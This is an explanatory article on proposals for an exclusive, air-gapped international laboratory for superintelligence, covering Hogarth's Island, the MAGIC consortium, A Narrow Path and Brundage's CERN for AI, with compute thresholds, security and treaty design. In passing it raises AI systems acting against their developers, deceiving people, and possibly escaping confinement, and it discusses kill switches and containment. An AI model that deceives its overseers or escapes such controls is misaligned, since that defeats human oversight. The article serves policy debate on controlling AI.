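# Proposals for an isolated, high-security international facility for superintelligence research

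## What Ian Hogarth proposed in 2023

Several writers on AI policy have proposed that governments allow the most powerful AI systems to be built only at a single international site, with tight security and no internet connection. The British investor Ian Hogarth made an early and widely read version of this proposal in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023. He called the site the Island. Experts would try to build superhuman AI there, and it would be illegal to try elsewhere. Nothing they built could go on sale until it was "provably safe".

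Supporters and critics of such a facility disagree mainly about whether anyone could secure it, whether isolation would make AI safer, whether governments could stop the same work elsewhere, and whether rival states would join. Hogarth described the Island in a few paragraphs of a long article, called it a thought experiment, and did not try to settle these questions. His exact wording still matters because later proposals share many of the Island's features, and later summaries have sometimes got those features wrong.

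### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a later and more detailed proposal for such a facility, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis conceded that the term has no agreed meaning. One definition they quoted, from OpenAI's charter, covers systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is a lower bar than matching humans at every intellectual task. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI.

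Hogarth thought the acronym AGI was too bland for what it described, so he wrote "God-like AI" instead. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, a news report on the essay, quoted his definition of the phrase as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision, and can transform the world around it. Hogarth thus presented the phrase as a more honest name for AGI but defined it as superintelligence. The difference matters when someone proposes to ban one of them. An AI system that could do any desk job as well as a competent person would be AGI on most definitions, but it is not clear that it would be God-like AI on his.

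Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Hogarth illustrated the difficulty with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to help make the oceans less acidic. UN officials know the danger of a badly stated objective, so they require that the by-products be non-toxic and not harm fish. The system comes up with a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone dies slowly. The system does what the officials asked, but they forgot to require that it preserve the oxygen in the atmosphere.

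Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model. They measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. Hogarth put the cost of a single training run at $100 million in an interview for TIME's short profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

A training run produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the theft of weights as a matter of security, which it defines as protecting an AI system from intruders. It reserves the word safety for whether the system causes serious harm, by accident or through misuse. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from the internet and every other outside network, in principle helps with both by keeping thieves from reaching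 the weights remotely and a misbehaving system from reaching outside computers.

### Hogarth and the spring of 2023

Hogarth wrote as an insider. He studied engineering at Cambridge, where he built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies, and later co-founded and ran the concert service Songkick, according to his biographical note in the *State of AI Report* (2021). He wrote that report, an annual survey of the field, with another investor, Nathan Benaich. By 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He told TIME that spending time with their founders had made him uncomfortable, because he learned things about where the technology was heading that were not public.

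He also held a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build AGI, and disclosed it in the essay. His interests pulled in different directions. A ban would presumably have hurt the Anthropic stake. But he planned to go on backing start-ups that worked on safety or on narrow uses of AI, and his scheme would have treated narrow AI much more gently. (Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, and he agreed to sell the holdings that conflicted with the job.)

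In the essay, Hogarth recounted asking a machine-learning researcher how far away AGI was and hearing that it was possible "from now onwards". He added that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He wrote that his shock gradually turned to anger that a small group of private companies was making the decisions without democratic oversight. A perfectly secure laboratory owned by one company would deal with the danger but not the lack of oversight, which probably explains why he wanted an intergovernmental body as well as isolation.

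OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories called on every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the labs would not agree. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, they did not explain how verification would work. More than 30,000 people signed, but the labs carried on. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that September that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as trapped in a "race to the bottom". Hogarth's essay, which appeared three weeks after the letter, sketched a standing rule about where the work could happen instead of a temporary pause.

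As part of his case against the companies, Hogarth wrote that fewer than 100 people worked on alignment across the core AGI labs. He put their share of the staff at 2% at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and about 7% at OpenAI.

Hogarth's head count dated from 2021 and was out of date. Six months before the essay, his own report, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), had estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at the large labs, up from under 100 the year before. The 2021 number is also somewhat uncertain, because the executive summary of that year's report gives fewer than 50 people working on safety full-time. The figures may differ partly because of who counts as a safety researcher and which labs count as large. Three hundred people is still not many for an industry that was spending $100 million on a training run, so his point about priorities mostly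 holds.

### The Island

Hogarth based the Island on an analogy with biology, where governments regulate different kinds of research very differently. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn what might arise in nature. Authorities control the experiments themselves because a laboratory accident could start an epidemic, and they have at times halted the work altogether. Companies are free to invent new drugs, but they must run clinical trials and win approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration before selling them. Hogarth suggested treating God-like AI like gain-of-function research and narrowly useful AI like new drugs.

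Drug-style and virus-style rules differ in when the state intervenes. Under drug-style rules, a developer could train a dangerous system and then fail the test, whereas the strictest virus-style rules would prohibit training it. The pause letter had cited the virus precedent too, listing gain-of-function research in a footnote among the technologies that society has paused.

Gain-of-function research is a weaker precedent than Hogarth suggested. He described it as subject to strict international regulation, but no treaty deals specifically with such experiments. The best-known halt, in the United States from 2014 to 2017, worked by withholding federal money, and a similar rule would not affect a company funded by private investors.

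Hogarth's Island proposal is an extreme version of the virus model. Experts trying to build God-like AI would continue their work in an "air-gapped enclosure" with the best security that humans can build. All attempts to build it elsewhere would become illegal, and a system could leave for commercial use only when it was provably safe.

In Hogarth's proposal, the experts inside the facility would work on building superintelligence. Later summaries sometimes describe it instead as a place for alignment research, where scientists work out how to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. Hogarth's experts would presumably have to do a great deal of alignment work to get anything released, but he did not require them to do it first or limit how capable a system they could build in the meantime. If they succeeded, the facility would contain a working superintelligence, possibly for years,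 before anyone had shown that it was safe.

Hogarth expected the idea to sound far-fetched, so he cited the precedent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. He took from it the lesson that states can remove the profit motive from potentially dangerous research by giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation.

Other people have usually invoked CERN as a model for pooling money and talent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes his plan as a pan-European organisation with equal funding from a majority of EU member states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists Hogarth among the advocates of a CERN for AI, stresses that projects like CERN cost more than any university,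 and some countries, could pay alone. It also distinguishes several meanings of the phrase: a shared computer for any large research project, a laboratory that trains frontier models safely and for broad benefit, a project devoted to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and a project devoted only to safety research.

Hogarth's Island is closest to the version of a "CERN for AI" that would develop frontier models, but it adds an air gap and a ban on building superintelligence elsewhere. CERN is a precedent for only part of his proposal, because it has never had a monopoly on particle physics.

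Towards the end of the essay, Hogarth stopped speaking hypothetically and wrote that he would support significant government regulation and a practical plan to turn the AI companies into an organisation like CERN. This is arguably a bigger demand than the Island, which governments could build from scratch and hire people to work in. Converting the companies would mean taking over firms that investors valued highly (OpenAI's funding round that April put it at $28.7 billion, according to TIME). Hogarth did not explain whether governments should buy, merge or compel them.

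Hogarth proposed that governments take control by regulating access to the most advanced hardware, and he thought they had through 2023 to do it. The leading labs were waiting for new chips that year, he wrote, and the models they trained on them in 2024 might use up to 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones. Regulating chips is a plausible approach because they are physical objects, which, as Hausenloy and colleagues argued, makes compute easier to detect than data or algorithms. Chips are also easier to regulate when few companies sell them, and Benaich and Hogarth had reported in October 2022 that one supplier, Nvidia, still firmly controlled the infrastructure for large-scale AI.

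The same report also found that small labs were quickly matching the large ones. One of them, Stability AI, had trained a leading image generator for under $600,000. A control that relies on training being expensive gets weaker as training gets cheaper, although an image generator is a long way from God-like AI. By the end of 2023, no government had rationed chips to its own AI companies. Hogarth had expected the race to continue, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments.

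### What he left out

Hogarth did not say which states would take part, or who would pass and enforce the law against other attempts, though he did write that any such solution would need extraordinary coordination between labs and nations. He gave no budget or site. He also set no rules for staff, such as who would be allowed in or whether scientists could work for a company after leaving the Island. These omissions do not discredit a thought experiment, and negotiators could in principle fill in most of the details.

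"Provably safe" is harder to define. Read strictly, it requires a mathematical proof that a system will always stay within some specification. Nobody knew how to give one for a model like GPT-4, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person chose, so the Island might never release anything. Even a correct proof wouldn't prevent the harm in Russell's example, because his catalyst met its specification. The phrase could also mean something looser, like very strong evidence, close to the pause letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Much would then depend on who judges the evidence, which Hogarth didn't specify. The Island's safety would be only as good as a committee's decision, made while commercial buyers waited for the result.

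He also left open where narrow AI ends and God-like AI begins. Regulators would need to know which rules apply before training starts, because under the virus model the training itself is the offence. Yet Hogarth wrote in the same essay that it is exceptionally difficult to predict when God-like AI will arrive, and a company can always claim that it is only building a better coding assistant. To enforce a ban, inspectors need something they can measure in advance. Compute is the obvious candidate, and Hogarth had already identified hardware as the means of control, but he never gave a figure for it, which Hausenloy and colleagues did six months later.

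## The case for one exclusive, highly secured facility

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis filled in many of the details that Hogarth had left out. They proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would set it up by treaty and ban the same work everywhere else. Miotti was then head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, a London AI company.

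Miotti did the most to promote the idea. Miotti presented it to a general audience in a TIME article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. Miotti and Wasil (2023) then built it into a set of recommendations in *Taking control* for the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to host.

### Why control would have to come before training

Under many schemes for regulating AI, a developer trains a model and somebody tests it afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this was too late for the most advanced systems, because a system might improve quickly during training. By the time testing starts, a thief could copy the weights, and the system may already be able to act against its developers. Governments control biological weapons before anyone engineers them. The equivalent for AI would be to supervise training runs constantly and be able to abort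 any that showed signs of dangerous abilities.

Two of the three had already taken a similar position that year. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) advised the UN to work on keeping AI under human control from the research stage onwards and to argue for halting dangerous research.

Miotti and Wasil added that the tests in responsible scaling policies are poor. In these voluntary documents, AI companies set out how they will test their models for dangerous abilities as the models become more powerful. The tests cover only scenarios that somebody has thought of, and nobody has a complete list. People have discovered new abilities in models long after companies released the models to millions of users. Miotti and Wasil also wrote that if a test did show that a trained model was dangerous, no company had a proven way to remove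 the danger.

The UK's AI Safety Institute has since conceded part of this, stating that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). But weak tests are a problem for MAGIC too, because its staff would need some way to tell that one system was safe before they built a more capable one.

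The other argument for a single facility concerns competition. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that developers can make a system more capable and easier to sell by connecting it to the internet and giving it more compute, so a competitive market will favour unsafe systems. They used the phrase "safety tax" for the speed or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. A company that accepts this loss falls behind one that doesn't. Miotti and Wasil found the same problem in the voluntary policies, which let a company abandon its own limits if it decided that a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. With a single legal developer, nobody would gain a competitive advantage by forgoing safety measures.

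The point about training does not by itself justify a monopoly. Governments could in principle license several laboratories and put inspectors in each one with the power to stop a run. Constant supervision is presumably easier at one site, but that is a matter of cost and convenience. The competition argument for a single developer is stronger, because licensed laboratories would still race each other. But it depends on the ban working. If a state secretly trained its own system and MAGIC's members suspected it, they would be under pressure to hurry again.

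### Exclusivity

Where Hogarth would have banned attempts to build God-like AI, Hausenloy and colleagues would have banned training runs above a limit on compute. They suggested that governments could use two levels:

- At or above a lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer would face mandatory oversight from its own government, with close monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits.
- At or above a higher "Horizon Threshold", the training run would be illegal by default.

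They suggested 10^24 FLOP as the limit for the ban and gave no figure for the lower level. Miotti and Wasil recommended the same limit and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. This is lower than the limits that governments later wrote into law. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and that a 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26. MAGIC's members would thus have banned training at a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the ban would have stopped companies from training models similar to one already on sale.

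Cloud-computing companies would do most of the early enforcement. Almost all AI developers rent or share these companies' computers, and Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that the companies already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. Each member state would order the cloud companies in its territory to refuse runs above the limit, and the members would check on one another.

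In the longer run, members would also have to control the chips. In 2023 most buyers could purchase advanced AI chips without any government tracking the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a directory of chips, and export controls to keep chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines away from states that stayed out or broke the rules. They thought this was feasible because so few organisations could train a leading model. They cited an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to do so. A later section examines whether governments could enforce these controls.

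They conceded that compute might become a worse guide to how dangerous a model is, because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms and a developer can reach the same level of ability with less compute each year. They proposed lowering the limit over time, which would gradually extend the ban to cheaper computers and to many more people than the original 30 or so.

Lowering the limit also makes it harder to keep their promise to leave narrow AI alone. They wrote that systems for medical imaging or fraud detection would carry on as before, which was probably right in 2023 because such systems used far less than 10^24 FLOP. But a compute limit applies to any large training run, whatever the model is for. If the limit fell far enough, or a narrow scientific model grew large enough, the developer would need an exemption, and somebody would have to decide whether the model was really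 narrow.

Other writers have proposed exclusive laboratories with different limits. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's plan for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which alone could train models above 10^23 FLOP. Nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, sort AI by risk instead of compute. They would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory, and would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. MAGIC has no fixed ceiling, so its staff could eventually build systems of any size if they could show that the systems were safe.

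### The safety mandate

MAGIC's main job would be to build advanced AI as safely as possible, even if that took much longer. Hausenloy and colleagues set out an order of work:

1. Researchers would start by experimenting with models at the level of the largest existing ones, such as GPT-4, and look for designs that people can understand and that have known limits.
2. They would aim first for a system that was about as capable as existing models and also provably safe.
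3. If they succeeded, they would slowly make their systems more capable.
4. If they could not show that a system was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough.

This is the biggest improvement on the Island, because Hogarth did not require his experts to solve alignment first. MAGIC's researchers would have to solve the safety problem at each level before going on to the next. The plan still relies on the words "provably safe", which Hausenloy and colleagues did not define any more than Hogarth did. (The section on isolation discusses what a proof could mean.)

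They wanted new designs because nobody understands the internal workings of current models well enough to know what the models can do. They quoted the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a company has deployed a model to a million people. A secure laboratory couldn't deploy a model that widely, so its researchers would need to learn a system's limits from its design or from experiments with far fewer users.

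Hausenloy and colleagues named two candidates for safer designs. Cognitive emulation, which was Conjecture's own research programme, is an attempt to build systems that reason in human-like steps and have predictable limits. The open agency model separates the part of a system that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. They admitted that there was little empirical evidence for such designs and that none could compete with a black-box system that used more compute.

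They also argued from first principles that a safe human-level intelligence must be possible, because humans have that level of intelligence and no single human has the power to wipe out the species. This seems right, but people are limited partly because they think slowly and nobody can copy them. A computer program with human-level abilities would not have either limit.

Safety research at MAGIC could also be dangerous if it leaked. For example, researchers might find a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller black-box model, which would make the system easier to understand and contain. A company that obtained the method could apply it to the largest available model and get a far more powerful system. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it with anyone outside, including scientists from member states. This would keep some of the research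 from outside safety researchers who might have spotted errors in it.

### Security and staff

MAGIC would be one of the most secure sites on Earth. Like the Island, it would have an air gap around its sensitive systems. Hausenloy and colleagues added specialised encrypted hardware, biometric locks, video surveillance and security patrols. Research would be compartmentalised so that each scientist knew only part of it. Applicants would have to pass a strict background check and then accept "lifestyle monitoring". The proposal compares this to the practice at nuclear sites, where officials look at employees' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections for signs that someone might become a threat.

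Staff would sign secrecy agreements and could go to prison for breaking them. They would also agree not to work on similar AI projects after they left. This promise would add little while the ban held, because most similar work would be illegal anyway. It would matter more for projects just under the compute limit, and a great deal if the ban collapsed and countries wanted to hire people who knew how MAGIC's systems worked.

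These are harsh terms for people who can earn very large salaries elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC to attract them with its funding, reputation and exclusive access to the most powerful computers. That is plausible for scientists who want to work on the most advanced systems and have nowhere else to do it. It is less clear that the best alignment researchers would accept compartmentalized work, since much of what they do involves studying how the parts of a whole system might go wrong together.

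The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and the US military concealed its purpose from the public until 1945. However, Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, so the secret was much less safe from the rival that mattered most. The proposal also cites the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a precedent for dividing researchers into separate groups. That is an awkward choice for an argument about containment, given the long dispute over whether the virus that causes Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory there. Neither example rules out good security, and a later section covers the evidence on whether the facility could achieve it.

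Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a politically neutral and geographically secure location and gave Singapore as an example. They cited its technical expertise, stable and technocratic government, and good relations with the United States and China.

They acknowledged that putting everyone in one place has drawbacks. Several research groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than a single group, and centralised control might suppress useful work. Moving everybody to one site might also be unnecessary, because researchers can do much of this work remotely. As a fallback, they suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They also mentioned a central "compute bank" that approved researchers could use remotely.

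The fallback, a network of sites, would help with the lack of diversity and could still have a joint monopoly over advanced AI. But it would give up much of the isolation. Guards would have more buildings to protect, and researchers at different sites would have to either exchange sensitive results or work without them. Remote access to the compute bank is even harder to combine with an air gap. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that a network would involve further trade-offs for security and control, but they didn't work them out.

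### Members and benefits

Governments would create MAGIC through an international treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that powerful states such as the United States and China would champion it, together with an initial group of supporters. The founders would have to make an early and credible promise that every other country could join. The more countries joined, the fewer places companies would have to continue banned work.

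Wide membership makes secrecy harder, because a laboratory that hires from every member state gives each of them a chance to place a spy in it. To deal with this, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that many countries take part in the moratorium but only a small number of people work on the most advanced systems. Recruiters would choose these people for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to keep a mix of nationalities.

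A country with no scientists at MAGIC would still have reasons to sign. A successful ban would make it safer, and it would gain some influence over a technology that private companies now control, as well as a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first benefits to be scientific, like those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MAGIC's staff would check that results were safe before releasing them. Sharing a discovery with another country costs very little, so every member could have it. Later, if MAGIC built general-purpose systems that people could control, these might automate a large share of human work, and the members would divide the profits fairly.

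The early benefits are a weaker incentive than they look, because a country could get much of the same from the companies and universities that already do this research. Narrow scientific AI would remain legal outside MAGIC, and a private company built AlphaFold. Only MAGIC could offer income from safe general-purpose AI, but under its own rules it might take decades to develop such AI, or never do so. Hausenloy and colleagues also gave no formula for dividing the income, which would be hard to agree on if the sums were as large as they expected.

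Miotti and Wasil also proposed that members put pressure on countries that stayed out by denying them advanced chips and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Countries that joined would get access to MAGIC's technical expertise, but this is hard to reconcile with the facility's vetting of research before sharing it even with members' scientists.

Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as a precedent for this sort of cooperation. The comparison is encouraging because nearly every government joined and the treaty worked. But manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals, or could see how to make them, whereas MAGIC's members would give up the most powerful AI systems before anyone had shown that a safe substitute was possible.

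Hausenloy and colleagues said they were not assessing whether their proposal was politically feasible, and they did not cover the laws a ban would need. They sketched a route in which the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development would each impose a moratorium at home. These national bans would become the basis for a treaty and then for MAGIC. They presented MAGIC as one possible solution among several, and thought other international bodies, such as a scientific observatory or an auditing agency, could work alongside it.

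The table compares their plan with Hogarth's.

| | The Island | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Illegal to try to build God-like AI elsewhere. No measurable limit. | Illegal to train above a compute limit elsewhere. Suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, to fall over time. |
| Security | An air gap and the best security that humans can build. | Air gap, encrypted hardware, biometric locks, patrols and compartments, probably on neutral territory. |
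| Access | Experts in AI. No rules for choosing or supervising them. | Vetted experts from many countries, with lifestyle monitoring, secrecy agreements and limits on later jobs. |
| Release | Commercial use only once a system is "provably safe". | Results leave only after safety checks. All members share the benefits. |
| Governance | An intergovernmental body, with CERN as the precedent. No named members. | A treaty open to all states, ideally with US and Chinese backing. No voting rules. |

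### An acceptable risk of extinction

Miotti and Wasil proposed a broader role for MAGIC, as a regulator and an emergency service as well as a laboratory. Its central task would be to keep the risk of human extinction from AI below an acceptable level, which MAGIC itself would set.

Miotti and Wasil divided AI development into three tiers by compute. Below a "danger threshold", MAGIC would leave developers alone. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only MAGIC could develop AI. Between the two, a company would have to persuade a national regulator certified by MAGIC that the extinction risk was acceptably low. The original proposal, by Hausenloy and colleagues, had a similar pair of thresholds but was less strict in the middle tier, where it asked for monitoring, reports and audits.

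Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, a company would have to stop until it had evidence of safety, whereas a voluntary scaling policy generally lets it carry on until someone finds evidence of danger. They suggested that a company might show, for example, that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system can't deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking through its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They admitted that AI experts don't know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If so, the middle tier would in practice have been a second ban until somebody found out how.

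Miotti and Wasil took the idea of a fixed risk limit from nuclear power. They cited a 1986 policy under which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of fatal cancer from a nuclear plant below 0.1% of the risk that people nearby already face from other causes. (They wrongly described this as a chance of less than 0.1% that a plant raises cancer risks.) They did not propose a figure for extinction, and the nuclear figure would not work. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, which no safety regulator would accept for a power station.

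Risk is also much harder to measure for AI than for nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers can use records of thousands of pumps and valves to estimate how often each part fails, then combine these figures into an estimate for the whole plant. No such records exist for superintelligent systems, so MAGIC's researchers would have to rely heavily on judgement, and two honest teams could easily reach estimates that differed a hundredfold. The rule would still be useful when a developer had no credible argument for safety at all, which Miotti and Wasil thought was the situation in 2023.

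MAGIC would also run a "kill switch". Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm if the risk became too high, and order companies and cloud providers to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. Governments would rehearse shutdowns regularly, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Unlike the rest of the plan, the kill switch does not need a new laboratory or a treaty, and one country could start it alone.

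MAGIC would have a conflict of interest. It would decide how much compute its potential competitors could use, certify the people who regulate them, and set the acceptable level of risk, while being the only organisation building the most dangerous systems. Miotti and Wasil said that both world leaders and MAGIC's researchers would have to be convinced before MAGIC developed anything more powerful. But the leaders would depend on MAGIC's staff for most of their information, since the ban would leave few independent experts with experience of such powerful systems.

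Under their timetable, one major country would impose a national limit immediately, a second summit would consider a treaty six months after the British one, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. Governments signed no such treaty in that time. Miotti and Wasil had also drafted a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report that it set a threshold of 10^21 FLOP for regulation, a thousand times lower than the one for MAGIC's monopoly, and that member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it.

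### What the authors have proposed since

Dennis later worked on a less drastic form of cooperation. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) examines how countries could assess the dangers of AI together. This is close to the scientific observatory that the MAGIC proposal mentioned as a possible complement.

Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a longer plan a year after MAGIC. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) has three phases. In the first, individual countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies would keep these limits in place despite rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control,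 including ways to measure intelligence and to design systems that are safe from the start.

*A Narrow Path* still includes an international laboratory, called GUARD, and one reader of the published summary compared the plan to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. But the laboratory is no longer central. The MAGIC proposal combined the ban and the facility in one scheme, and researchers would have started work on GPT-4-level systems immediately. In *A Narrow Path*, the ban comes first and has to last two decades.

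The later plan is also more specific about who would be in charge. *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024), a set of questions and answers from a webinar with Miotti and others, reproduces a passage on how the second phase would be governed. An executive board similar to the UN Security Council would include the major member states as permanent members, each with a veto. An audience member objected that vetoes had wrecked the 1946 plans for international control of nuclear technology. Robert Whitfield, chair of trustees at the One World Trust, replied that governments could agree much more quickly on a treaty with vetoes, and suggested a stronger one later.

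Another question in the same exchange was whether dangerous AI experiments could take place in strictly secure environments, as some biomedical research does. Wood, who had chaired the webinar, was doubtful. He pointed to the long history of leaks from supposedly secure biological laboratories, and thought some AI systems might be powerful enough to escape any confinement. He preferred to forbid certain experiments altogether, even in a secure facility, until it was clear they would be safe, if that ever happened.

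By 2026 Miotti was arguing for prohibition without mentioning a shared facility. In February he discussed a ban on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. In June *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) called for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement based on "trust but verify". Each member would stop superintelligence development on its own territory, and together they would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the group who attempted it. Miotti wrote that no technical solution was in sight for controlling AI systems vastly smarter than people.

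He thought that governments could monitor such a ban because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers and on data centres that are easy to see from space. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print them. He also warned that within a few years better algorithms and chips might reduce the resources needed so much that monitoring became impossible. He and his co-authors had conceded this weakness in 2023, but he now treated it as a reason to act quickly.

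Miotti's main analogy was from the beginning a system based on inspection. In the TIME article, he compared a limit on compute with the international controls on uranium, which allow many countries to hold uranium and run reactors while inspectors check that nobody diverts the material into weapons. Those controls have never required all nuclear research to take place at one site. His more recent article leaves out the laboratory, though this may not mean much, since a short article on a ban has no need to describe what might come after it. Still, MAGIC always depended on a ban, and Miotti is now arguing for one that could work on its own.

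## The rival positions: a shared project, a ban with inspection, and no central control

Hogarth's Island proposal combined an isolated site for building superintelligence with a law against building it anywhere else. The rival positions give up one or both of these. Miotti came to argue for a ban that could work without a laboratory, other writers have proposed a shared laboratory without a ban, and some critics of global controls want neither.

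### A shared project that starts small

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), Miles Brundage proposed that companies and countries gradually merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project. Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he was head of policy research. He called the project a "CERN for AI", though he wasn't sure he would keep using the name.

Brundage argued that competition scatters the people who know how to make AI safe. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable AI. If such people worked together on a project far ahead of all others, they could take their time when they found a problem. He also thought that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so its builders should answer to all of humanity, not only to shareholders or the citizens of one country.

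The project would have four steps, although he expected them to overlap:

1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They speed up safety research together and agree on a plan for making AI more capable without losing control of it.
3. They pool their computers, engineers and methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, partly by giving people access to weaker versions of the AI.

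Security comes first because a project that pools everyone's best methods is an attractive target for thieves. Brundage wanted the highest of the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, has defined for model weights. A data centre at that level could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the world's best state hackers. He wrote that the only secure AI data centres were small. Some chips have a protected area that is harder to steal from, but a full-sized model doesn't fit inside it. AI companies have little power to demand better chips while they are all struggling to get the existing ones, so he thought governments would have to push the manufacturers. Government hackers, perhaps from the US National Security Agency, would regularly attack the project to test its defences.

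Although the weights would be closely guarded, most of the project would be public. Outsiders would know who could use the AI and who could change its goals. Staff would have strong protection if they exposed a false claim by the leadership. Outside scientists could study the most advanced models on site or through specially designed software interfaces.

This clearly departs from the Island, because an interface that outside scientists can use connects the project to the outside world, however carefully engineers restrict it. Brundage accepted that risk because he thought excessive secrecy would weaken security by keeping critics away from the design, and would convince other countries that the members were trying to race ahead of them. He did want to try dividing up knowledge of the algorithms so that a defector could reveal only part of it, but he worried that too much division would make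 it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

The project would grow through small, matching commitments. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might do the same, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. No company or country would have to take a large commercial or military risk at any one time.

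Brundage wanted the United States to lead from the beginning. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) would join early to help with security. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips, would also join early. He hoped every country would eventually take part. He thought China's membership was too important to postpone for long, and that a successful, transparent first step might make it possible.

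Competing with Brundage's project might remain legal, at least in the early years. Members would monitor outside projects, as governments already do, and rely on having more computers and more talent to outpace them. Hogarth would have made the Island a legal monopoly from the first day.

That makes the size of the lead critical. Brundage acknowledged that the project could slow down only for as long as it took outsiders to catch up. He conceded that some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, might be dangerous in anyone's hands even if the project had much better AI. He also expected the third step to speed up AI progress, since no single company has most of the world's computing power and each has methods the others lack. He called this the most dangerous step if members handled it carelessly, but thought even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the existing race.

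This last judgement is hard to accept without more evidence. If the members pooled their methods and then fell out, or if spies stole those methods, several competitors would have better AI than they would have built alone. Brundage's answer is to complete the security work before pooling anything important. That order is sensible, but competing companies would have to stick to it while rivals outside the project kept improving.

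### A European CERN for AI

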